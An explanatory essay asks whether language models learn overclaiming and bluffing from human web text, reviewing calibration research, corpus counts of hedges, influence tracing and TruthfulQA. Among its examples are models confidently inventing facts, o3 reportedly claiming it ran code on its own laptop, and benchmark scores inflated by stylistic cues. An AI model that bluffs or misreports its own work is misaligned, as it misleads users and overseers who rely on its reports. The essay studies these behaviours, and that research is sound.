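# Do language models inherit human overclaiming and bluffing from web text?

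## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, write fluently on almost any subject, but they often state falsehoods confidently. Researchers call a plausible false statement a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

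The same authors asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, with three different years, all wrong. Those models are now old, but newer ones still make up answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, April 2026) describes asking chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered with a term from statistics, Claude with an investment fund and DeepSeek with a group-buying scheme. All three were wrong, and none asked where the abbreviation came from.

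One common explanation is that language models overclaim and bluff because they learn to imitate web text, where people often sound surer than they should. This is plausible, but there are at least three other explanations, and choosing between them requires some idea of how developers make a chatbot.

### How a chatbot learns to write

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation, and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that really came next becomes a little more probable. This repeats across a very large collection of text, called the corpus, which comes mostly from the web. The procedure scores the model only on how well it predicts the text, whether or not the text is true.

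Prediction of this kind still takes a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28. To continue it correctly, a model needs the procedure for multi-digit multiplication.

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. It continues documents. Given a transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, it will write the assistant's next line, so it can already serve as a crude chatbot. It doesn't look anything up on its own. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software around it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, so a model asked three times for the same person's birthday can give three different dates.

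Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A habit in a finished chatbot can therefore come from the corpus or from the scoring, and observing the chatbot alone is not enough to tell which.

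### Overclaiming and bluffing

The word "overclaiming" comes from survey research. In 1972 Phillips and Clancy asked people how familiar they were with consumer items that did not exist, and treated any claim of familiarity as a distortion. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a fuller test that mixes real items with invented ones, called foils. Its 150 items cover ten categories, from fine arts to consumer products, and three of the fifteen items in each category are foils. Respondents rate their familiarity with each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). The physical sciences items include the Manhattan Project, plate tectonics and the photon, alongside the foils "cholarine", "ultra-lipid" and "plates of parallax".

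Claiming to know a real item counts as a hit, and claiming to know a foil counts as a false alarm. Paulhus and colleagues compute two scores from these. Accuracy measures how well a person's claims separate real items from foils. Bias measures how readily the person claims to know any item, real or not, and is roughly the average of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A respondent who claims to know all 150 items gets every hit but also every false alarm, and so has no accuracy and high bias. A person can also score high on both measures. For example, someone who knows literature well may still claim to recognise an author who never existed.

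Paulhus and colleagues argue that chronic overclaimers believe their claims. They infer this because students overclaimed even on anonymous forms, with nobody to impress, and because overclaiming correlated with a measure of self-deception but not, under ordinary conditions, with a measure of deliberate impression management. This inference is not conclusive. Students claimed less when the researchers warned them about foils and more when asked to make a good impression, so they had some control over their overclaiming. Some false alarms may also be honest mistakes, because "cholarine" looks like "chlorine".

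Researchers have since given questionnaires of this type to language models, but for models "overclaiming" must cover more than claimed familiarity with terms. It means claiming more knowledge, certainty, scope or completed work than one has grounds for. As an example involving completed work, Marks and colleagues mention that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sometimes reported that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro.

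Bluffing, a narrower term, means giving a specific, confident answer without an adequate basis for it. Kalai and colleagues compare it to what students do in written exams, and note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". The word implies intent in poker, but not when applied to a model. A bluff can also be correct. A model that states a random date as Kalai's birthday will be right about one time in 365. It is bluffing either way, although only a wrong answer is a hallucination.

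Overclaiming and bluffing are not the same as lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it is false, and intends the other person to believe it. The statement itself may be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells the guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied. Someone who says something false but believes it has made an honest error, and if they had good grounds, such as a misprint in a reliable encyclopedia, they have not overclaimed either. Speakers who say whatever suits the moment without caring whether it is true are not lying on the traditional definition, because they do not believe that what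 they say is false.

Overclaiming can overlap with all of these, because it means claiming more than one's grounds support, whatever the speaker's state of mind. A job applicant who invents a qualification overclaims and lies, while a student who sincerely remembers "ultra-lipid" from school only overclaims. Researchers can therefore measure overclaiming in language models without first settling whether a model believes or intends anything.

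### Confidence and calibration

An answer like "15-06" can go wrong in more than one way. The model assigns that continuation an internal probability, which a chatbot's user normally never sees. This probability may be inaccurate, for instance if the model gives 90% to dates that are right one time in five. The model can also express a stated confidence, in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a figure ("80% confident"). The stated confidence may disagree with the internal probability because it is more generated text, not a direct measurement of that probability.

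Most answers, however, contain no statement of confidence, and readers tend to take them as certain. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, explains that cooperative speakers acknowledge uncertainty when they have it. A sentence with no such signal therefore suggests that the speaker is confident. The survey cites a Columbia Journalism Review test from March 2025 in which chatbots had to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer.

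Suppose a model has no information about Kalai's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same small probability. Those probabilities are appropriate, but if the software draws one date and prints it without a caveat, the wording makes the answer look certain.

Linguists call an expression that weakens a claim a hedge, as in "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", and one that strengthens it a booster, as in "I am sure that you misunderstood this paragraph". Some papers call them weakeners and strengtheners. These expressions are imperfect guides to what a speaker thinks. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people hedge out of politeness, and more so towards managers and teachers. The words are also vague. In the experiments they review, "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

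Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time (Pavlovic, 2025, *Understanding Model Calibration*). Likewise, if a model gives ten answers with 70% confidence and seven are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only four are right, it is overconfident. A fully calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence.

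The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, which Naeini and colleagues proposed in 2015 and which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to modern classifiers. One sorts *n* answers by confidence into *M* bands of equal width, compares average confidence with the share of correct answers in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

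$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in band *m*, $|B_m|$ is their number, acc is the share that are correct and conf is their average confidence. Pavlovic works through nine predictions by a program that labels pictures as cat, dog or toad. With five bands, two are empty and the others look like this:

| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
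|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.67 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an error of about 0.10. Zero would be perfect.

The measure has well-known weaknesses. Its value depends on the number of bands. With ten instead of five, the same nine predictions give about 0.18 (if 0.70 counts in the band that ends there). It is also a poor measure of knowledge. Pavlovic describes a program that answers "cat" with 70% confidence for every picture in a set where seven out of ten show cats. Its calibration error is zero, even though it cannot tell which pictures show cats.

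Researchers can compute the error from a model's internal probabilities or from its stated confidence, and the same model may do well on one and badly on the other. A flat assertion includes no confidence level, so researchers have to assign one. If readers take flat assertions as certain, the natural choice is 100%. A model that makes only flat assertions and is right a third of the time then has an error of about 0.67, however good its internal probabilities are.

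### Four explanations

Suppose someone removed every passage in the corpus whose writer bluffs, then trained the same model again on the rest. How much would the new model bluff?

According to the copying explanation, models bluff because people bluff in the text they learned from. This resembles what programmers call "garbage in, garbage out", and Kalai and colleagues accept that base models may replicate factual errors from their corpora. But repeating a particular falsehood, such as a popular myth, is different from learning a habit. Presumably no web page gives three different birthdays for Kalai, so a model that does so would have to have copied the habit of answering without grounds. If copying is the main cause, a model trained on text without bluffing should bluff very little, and its base model should already show the improvement before any post-training.

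On the missing-knowledge explanation, models would overclaim even if every writer were honest and well informed. People who know a birthday state it flatly, while those who don't mostly write nothing, so their ignorance rarely appears in the corpus. A model sees "was born on" followed by a date often enough to learn the form, but it may see a particular person's birthday once or never. It therefore learns how knowledgeable people write without learning everything they knew. Removing bluffs would change rather little, because the model learns the form from accurate text by people with good reason to be confident. Kalai and colleagues have a theorem to this effect for base models, and they predict that most hallucinations would remain even if all errors were removed and admissions of ignorance were added.

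The incentive explanation attributes bluffing mainly to what happens after pretraining. Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know" when unsure. Developers who select and train models for such scores will get models that guess. A reward model that gives confident answers higher scores would have the same effect. If this explanation is right, the clean corpus might well produce a base model that overclaims less, but post-training would still teach it to bluff, and the finished assistant would be much like today's.

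Under the persona explanation, a model bluffs because it plays a character who would be expected to know. Marks and colleagues hold that a model learns during pretraining to write as many characters, or personas, both real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that character is a well-read expert with an answer to everything, then the likely next line after a question is an answer, whether or not the model has the information. The effect of removing bluffs from the training text is less clear under this explanation. Bluffing might fall somewhat, because the model would lose some characters it could imitate, such as the pundit who is always sure. But real experts would remain, as would fictional all-knowing computers, whose answers are correct within their stories, and a model playing one of them would keep answering. The character that post-training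 selects should matter more, and changing it should alter the amount of bluffing even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

All four explanations can be partly true at once. A model may not have learned Kalai's birthday, have been trained on text by many people who guess, be playing a character who ought to know the date, and have gone through training that never rewarded declining to answer. The clean corpus would not separate all four. A large fall in bluffing would favour copying, but a small one would leave the other three possible. Telling those three apart requires comparing rare facts with common ones, a base model with the assistant that developers made from it, and one character with another in the same model.

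## How certainty is expressed in web text, and whether models copy it

The copying explanation is that people on the web often sound surer than they should, and that models pick up the habit from them. One way to check the first claim is to count words in a corpus. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, did this for the Stack Exchange part of The Pile, a popular open collection of pretraining text. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming.

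### Hedges and boosters on Stack Exchange

They searched for five hedges and seven boosters. The hedges were about twice as common in answers as in questions, at 436 against 222 per million words. Boosters went the other way, with 104 per million words in answers and 280 in questions. Their detailed counts show which phrases drive these totals:

| Expression | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
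|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| Four other hedges, such as "it might be" | 60.1 | 133.5 |
| **All hedges** | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| Six other boosters, such as "I'm sure" | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| **All boosters** | 279.6 | 103.7 |

People who answer questions on Stack Exchange use these hedges four times as often as these boosters. A chatbot is usually answering questions too, so if it copied their wording, it would hedge a lot. But ChatGPT hedged in only 7.5% of its responses in the Columbia Journalism Review test, which is hard to explain as copying. Base models hedge more than the assistants that developers make from them, so some of the difference probably comes from post-training.

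The result for boosters is weaker than it looks, because "I know" accounts for almost all of the difference between questions and answers. Without that phrase, boosters are equally common in both, at about 35 per million words. People asking for help presumably often write "I know" to say what they already understand, as in "I know how to do this in Python, but...". A plain search for the phrase would also count "as far as I know", which is a hedge. The result for hedges is more robust, since even without "I think" they are more than twice as common in answers as in questions.

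Even the hedges may not express much doubt. Zhou and colleagues sorted the uses of "I think" and "I'm sure" in a sample of posts by hand. In 25 cases, people answering questions used "I think" to give an instruction or a correction politely, as in "I think this should work for you". In questions, "I'm sure" was often not a claim to knowledge. In 34 cases the writer was admitting ignorance or trying to fit in with the group ("I'm sure it's a simple error"), and in 22 the writer was narrowing down the problem.

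### What a phrase count misses

Most sentences contain none of these expressions. The twelve phrases together occur about 540 times per million words of answers, or about once every ninety sentences if a sentence averages twenty words. The other sentences may contain different hedges or boosters, but many are flat assertions, such as "This function returns a list", which readers tend to take as certain. A writer who states a guess this way has overclaimed without using a booster. A phrase search cannot identify these cases because that would require checking what evidence each writer had.

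The counts also leave out everyone who didn't post. Suppose 500 people open a question about an obscure error message and four of them know the cause. Those four may answer, while most of the others close the page. The corpus then contains a question and four answers, with no sign that nearly everyone who read the question couldn't answer it. A model trained on many such threads will learn that an answer follows a question, and will have few examples of "I don't know" as a reply.

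This is only an argument, because nobody can count the posts that people never wrote. If it is right, it supports the missing-knowledge explanation over copying. All four people in the example knew what they were talking about, so a model that learned from them to answer every question would have learned it from text that contained no bluffs.

### Other kinds of writing

Stack Exchange is a small and unusual part of the web. Ulmer and colleagues compared 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers from arXiv, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg. The mix of hedges and boosters differed considerably among the four sources. A model trained on all of them would therefore learn from text that expresses certainty in several different ways.

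*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reviews earlier research on hedging, including the largest study of hedging across the sections of scientific articles, by Yao and colleagues in 2023. They counted hedging words in 2,652 articles that the journal Science published between 1997 and 2021 and found that hedges had become less common, which they linked to a more promotional style of science writing. The review also reports that hedging is more common in English academic texts about education than in Malay ones.

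More recent changes vary by field. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compared abstracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedging declined in AI, statistics and quantitative biology but increased on medRxiv, a server for medical papers. Expressions of certainty rose faster than before in statistics and on medRxiv, with no clear change in AI or quantitative biology. These are also word counts, so they don't show whether the claims became less justified. Some of the newer text was probably drafted with a chatbot, so a model trained on it may be copying another model.

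None of these studies covers marketing copy, which probably contains more boosters than any of the genres above. This gap may favour critics of the copying explanation. Still, answers to strangers' questions, the text that most resembles a chatbot's work, contain a lot of hedging.

### Percentages

A model can also state its confidence as a number, and people use some numbers much more often than others. Zhou and colleagues counted percentages in a sample of The Pile and found large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%, with smaller ones at other multiples of five and ten. Some of these percentages don't express how sure the writer is, such as "width:100%" in web page code, "100% organic" on food sold in shops, and the 95% confidence intervals that scientists report.

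Even in ordinary sentences, writers rarely use "100%" to express complete certainty. After removing code and similar uses, Zhou and colleagues examined 100 examples of "100%", half from questions and half from answers. Writers negated it in 44 examples, as in "is not always 100% reliable". Twenty-two examples expressed the writer's own uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

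Ulmer and colleagues found that 100 is especially common in news articles, often in quotations from people who say they are completely certain, and that 50 is much more frequent in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. A model that has to produce a confidence figure could therefore give particular numbers because they are common, whatever its chance of being right.

### Whether models follow these patterns

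To see whether models do this, Ulmer and colleagues compared how often each expression occurred in the four collections with how often six commercial chatbots used it. The chatbots, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered exam questions on many subjects. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.33 to 0.53 for hedges and boosters and from 0.06 to 0.47 for percentages, so some of the percentage rankings were almost unrelated.

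This correlation is what one would expect from a model that has learned English, whether or not it has learned to overclaim. Even people who are careful about what they claim use "probably" more often than "conceivably". Ulmer and colleagues also point out that they don't know whether the chatbots were trained on these texts.

In a study of argumentative essays, newer models used empty hedges more often than human writers did. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the human essays date from before November 2022. Bakhshi distinguishes genuine signs of uncertainty, which refer to evidence or limit a claim, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without doing either. The models' essays had about 0.11 instances of performed hesitancy per sentence,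 compared with about 0.06 for both experts and non-experts.

The models also ended 24% of their essays on an open question, compared with 3% for the experts and 8% for the other writers. Their rate of genuine signs of uncertainty fell between those of the two human groups. If the models were simply copying human manners, all their rates would be expected to be close to the human ones. They show a human mannerism at twice the human rate, so something other than copying must have amplified it.

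Each prompt in Bakhshi's study told the model to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which could easily produce a lot of hesitant phrasing. Bakhshi thinks the instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, but reports no comparison without it. A language model did the annotation, and Bakhshi did not formally check its labels against human ones. All four models had been post-trained, so the extra hesitancy may well have come from that training.

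### Putting confident phrases into a prompt

Zhou and colleagues tested how a model responds to confident or tentative wording. They took a trivia question, added the start of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's..." or "I think it's...", and let the model finish the sentence. They tried fifty such openings on 200 questions from each of three trivia or search collections and on 53 questions about capital cities.

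The largest version of GPT-3, a base model from 2020, was right more often after hedged openings (47%) than after confident ones (40%). Some differences between individual phrases were much larger. On one trivia set, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". On the capital-city questions, accuracy was 100% after many openings but 14% after "We realize it's".

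Phrases that take the truth of the answer for granted, such as "we know" and "we realize", caused most of the drop in accuracy. The gap between boosters and hedges was smaller in better models. A later GPT-3 model that had been through post-training scored 59% after boosters and 64% after hedges, and GPT-4, in 2023, scored 79% and 82%. The result is therefore about old models, and the gap was only three points in the newest of them.

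Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models were mimicking their training data. Confident phrases are more common in questions, where the writer doesn't have the answer, and hedges are more common in answers. A model that has learned this association would continue a hedged opening with text more like a real answer, because hedged text is more likely to come from someone answering a question.

The word counts support this only loosely. The difference in boosters between questions and answers comes almost entirely from "I know", which none of the fifty openings uses, although one has "We know it's". "It must be" is about twice as common in answers as in questions, yet as an opening on questions from the quiz show Jeopardy!, it came second only to using no opening. That fits the general idea that a phrase brings its usual context with it, but not the claim that boosters as a group are typical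 of questions.

Percentages gave a similar result. The researchers tried seven phrasings on each of the four sets, with figures from 0% to 100%. In 21 of the 28 combinations, GPT-3 gave the right answer a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%". They link this to how often people write that they are *not* 100% sure. The explanation is plausible but indirect, since the prompts did not contain "not". The stated percentages also matched accuracy poorly. After "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 was right on 57% of the trivia questions.

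In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues used about fifty examples to teach GPT-3 to add expressions of certainty or doubt itself, instead of supplying them, and then tested it on 100 trivia questions. When it was taught to add hedges, 74% of its hedged answers were right, compared with 83% of its unhedged ones, so the hedges were somewhat informative about accuracy. When it was taught to add boosters such as "I'm sure", it was right 80% of the time with a booster and 79% without, so the boosters barely helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

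### Tracing stated confidence back to documents

A more direct method is to look for the training documents behind a particular statement of confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) built a tool for this, TracVC, in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They applied it mainly to the OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data. TracVC works in four steps.

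1. The model answers a question in as few words as possible. The researchers then ask for the probability that the answer is correct, and it gives a number between 0 and 1.
2. A search engine retrieves two sets of ten training documents. One set shares words with the question and answer, and the other shares words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave. Xia and colleagues call these content-related and confidence-related documents.
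3. TracVC estimates how much each document influenced the response. Training on a document adjusts the model's internal numbers in a certain direction, and the gradient describes that direction. If a document and the model's response have similar gradients, training on the document would also have made the response more likely.
4. The tool compares every content-related document with every confidence-related one, and counts how often each kind has the higher influence score.

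The score in the third step is the cosine similarity between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. If $g(d)$ is the gradient for a document and $g(x_i)$ the gradient for the whole exchange about question *i*, the influence score is

$$\psi_i(d) = \frac{g(d)\cdot g(x_i)}{\|g(d)\|\,\|g(x_i)\|}$$

The final figure is the content-over-confidence ratio, or ccr. With $T_i$ as the set of content-related documents for question *i* and $F_i$ as the set of confidence-related ones, it is

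$$\text{ccr} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{t \in T_i,\, f \in F_i} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\psi_i(t) > \psi_i(f)\bigr]}{\sum_i \sum_{t \in T_i,\, f \in F_i} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\psi_i(t) < \psi_i(f)\bigr]}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula divides the number of comparisons the content-related documents win by the number they lose. A ratio above 1 suggests that the stated confidence comes more from text about the subject than from text that merely contains words like "confidence" and "probability", and a ratio below 1 suggests the opposite.

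Across five sets of questions, nearly 5,000 in all, Xia and colleagues found the following ratios for the finished assistants:

| Model | Pretraining documents | Post-training documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions. Xia and colleagues conclude that the largest model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns of style, but their evidence comes from only one larger model. They also tested versions from different stages of post-training, along with a Llama model whose post-training data is public. In later stages, the ratio rose in some models and fell in others, but it generally didn't cross 1. Pretraining may therefore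 largely determine which side of 1 a model falls on.

However, the differences between the models deserve little weight. For OLMo2-13B, the content-related documents had the higher average score, although they lost most of the individual comparisons. The ratios also reflect fairly modest differences. Ignoring ties, 0.78 means content-related documents won 44% of the comparisons, and 1.42 means they won 59%.

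Another problem is that the score's second gradient covers the whole exchange, including the question and the answer, not just the stated confidence. When Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out, the combined ratios hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the method reveals little about the stated confidence in particular.

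Xia and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The search matches words, so it misses documents that discuss the same subject in different terms, and the choice of ten documents per set is arbitrary. Influence scores of this kind can poorly predict what would happen if someone removed a document and retrained the model. The researchers also used a single index of one corpus, Dolma v1.7, to stand in for the pretraining data of all the OLMo models, so the results depend on how well that index matches each model's actual pretraining data.

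TracVC doesn't check whether the influential documents overclaim, so even a perfect version would leave part of the copying explanation untested. It would count a statistics lesson on confidence intervals as confidence-related even if the author was careful. A model could therefore have a low ratio even if it learned the form of a confidence statement from people who used it properly.

### Copying a false belief

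There is much better evidence that models copy people's false beliefs. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the training text. GPT-3's answer that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis is an example, because many people have written the same thing. The paper contrasts this with arithmetic errors, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123, which is too small by about a factor of ten and presumably wasn't learned from the training text.

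TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and each invites a popular misconception. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access did so for 94% of a sample of 250. The researchers wrote many of the questions with GPT-3 in mind and discarded ones it consistently got right, so the test was harder for GPT-3 than a random set of questions about myths would have been.

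Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", the next size up said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. We would expect this pattern if the errors came from copying, since larger models predict their training text better, including its superstitions.

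Lin and colleagues tested whether odd wording might have caused the models' false answers. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. Both results suggest that the misconceptions themselves were the cause.

Repeating a myth is different from bluffing. The people who wrote about broken mirrors mostly believed the superstition or were describing it, and the model had plenty of text to draw on. Removing superstitions from a corpus should improve a model's answers about mirrors but would help little with its answers about Kalai's birthday.

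TruthfulQA is also of little use for measuring how confident a model sounds, because it counts "I don't know" and "No comment" as truthful. The best GPT-3 set-up gave answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time, and another 37% of its answers were true but uninformative. A base model could therefore give noncommittal answers when the prompt encouraged them, which is evidence against the idea that it had learned only to sound sure.

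### What later models score

TruthfulQA scores no longer fall as models get larger. In January 2025 the TruthfulQA team reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now tended to score highest. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, was probably close to human performance on a new version with two answer choices. Scores seemed to improve with size even among base models. But base models still did substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability, so post-training appears to remove many copied misconceptions.

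High TruthfulQA scores should be interpreted with care, because the answer choices contain clues to which one is true. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that a few simple rules could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The newer two-answer version has a milder form of this problem. In *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026), a simple classifier using only six features of style, such as length, hedging and negation, picked the true answer 68.9% of the time. True answers tend to be longer and more hedged, and 25% of them open with a negation such as "No", against 6% of false ones. A model could therefore gain points by preferring cautious wording.

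Tests in which the model writes its own answer avoid this shortcut. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters answered 70% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, as judged by another model, but got only 4% right on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 76% on TruthfulQA for another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but does not report how many questions it answered. The DeepSeek result is more useful here because it shows that a model can resist most popular myths and still lack nearly all the facts that a recall test asks for. Questions about those missing facts give it an opportunity to bluff.

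### How firmly pretraining fixes these habits

Experiments show that models can acquire false beliefs from their training text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued a model's pretraining on text that contained false facts, and early in that training the model gave coherent justifications for the false claims. This is strong evidence because the researchers controlled what the text contained. An equivalent test of whether models copy bluffing would add or remove bluffs while keeping the facts the same.

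Any such test will have to account for how unstable base models can be. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined copies of the OLMo 3 models saved at many points during pretraining. In one test, they showed each copy correctly labelled claims that were obviously true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They then asked about claims where the truth is surprising, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned to recognise what *sounds* true would do badly on these.

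Across its saved copies, a model would do well, suddenly start going by what sounded true, and then recover, while its scores on ordinary tests stayed steady. Wen and colleagues saw the same swings in simple arithmetic, where the examples happened to have the answers 1, 2 and 3 and the model had to avoid continuing the sequence. The larger OLMo 3 model scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Anyone comparing two corpora using one saved copy of each model could easily mistake a swing like this for an effect of the data.

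## Whether models are overconfident in the same way as people

If models learned overconfidence from people's writing, they should misjudge their own knowledge in much the same way people do. Psychologists have measured people's overconfidence since at least the 1970s, so there is plenty of human data to compare models with.

Overconfidence can take three forms. Someone who expects to get 18 questions right and gets 15 has overestimated their score. Someone who wrongly thinks they did better than most others has overplaced themselves, and someone who is too certain of an answer is overprecise. A person can show one form without another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who is convinced that she failed an exam she passed. She underestimated her score but was too certain that she had failed.

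The best-known pattern is the hard-easy effect, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described in 1977. People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Moore and Healy found the opposite pattern in 2008 when people compared themselves with others, as Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. People tend to think they beat others on easy tests and did worse than others on hard ones. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people's estimates of their own scores are closer to the middle than the real scores, and their estimates of other people's scores are closer still. On an easy test where everyone gets 90%, a person might guess 80% for themselves and 70% for everyone else.

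### The hard-easy effect in models

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. Most were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam.

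These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty but keeps the task the same. The model is given an American's sex and current age and guesses the age at which that person will die. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. On average, the models stated a 34.2% probability of being within one year, when the real figure was 9.6%. They stated an 80.5% probability of being within twenty years, when the real figure was 92.0%. Like people, the models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one.

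### Why this resemblance proves little

Suppose a speaker always reports 75% confidence. They will be 35 points overconfident on a hard test where they get 40% of the answers right, and 20 points underconfident on an easy one where they get 95% right. This looks just like the hard-easy effect, even though the speaker's confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

The same thing happens if confidence responds to difficulty too weakly. Let $a$ be accuracy on a test and let stated confidence be $c = \alpha + \beta a$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly confidence follows accuracy. Overconfidence is then

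$$c - a = \alpha - (1 - \beta)\,a$$

Whenever $\beta$ is less than 1, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises. For example, a speaker with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$ is 20 points overconfident on the first test and 7.5 points underconfident on the second. For the speaker who always says 75%, $\beta$ is zero.

One of the models came very close to that case. These are some of the results for the LSAT and SAT questions:

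| Model | LSAT: stated confidence | LSAT: right | SAT: stated confidence | SAT: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 29% | 68% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 36% | 79% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 34% | 86% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 95% | 87% | 94% |
| o3 | 82% | 97% | 76% | 98% |

Claude 3 Haiku stated almost the same confidence on a test it mostly failed and on one it mostly passed. GPT-4o was more confident on the test it did worse on.

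In LifeEval, Michael and colleagues measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. This slope is about 1 if a model's confidence never changes and 0 if it follows the real probability exactly. It was 0.996 for Claude 3 Haiku. It averaged 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Some reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses hardly ever showed clear signs of this, and its slope was still 0.18. The human-looking pattern is therefore strongest in the models whose confidence changes least with difficulty.

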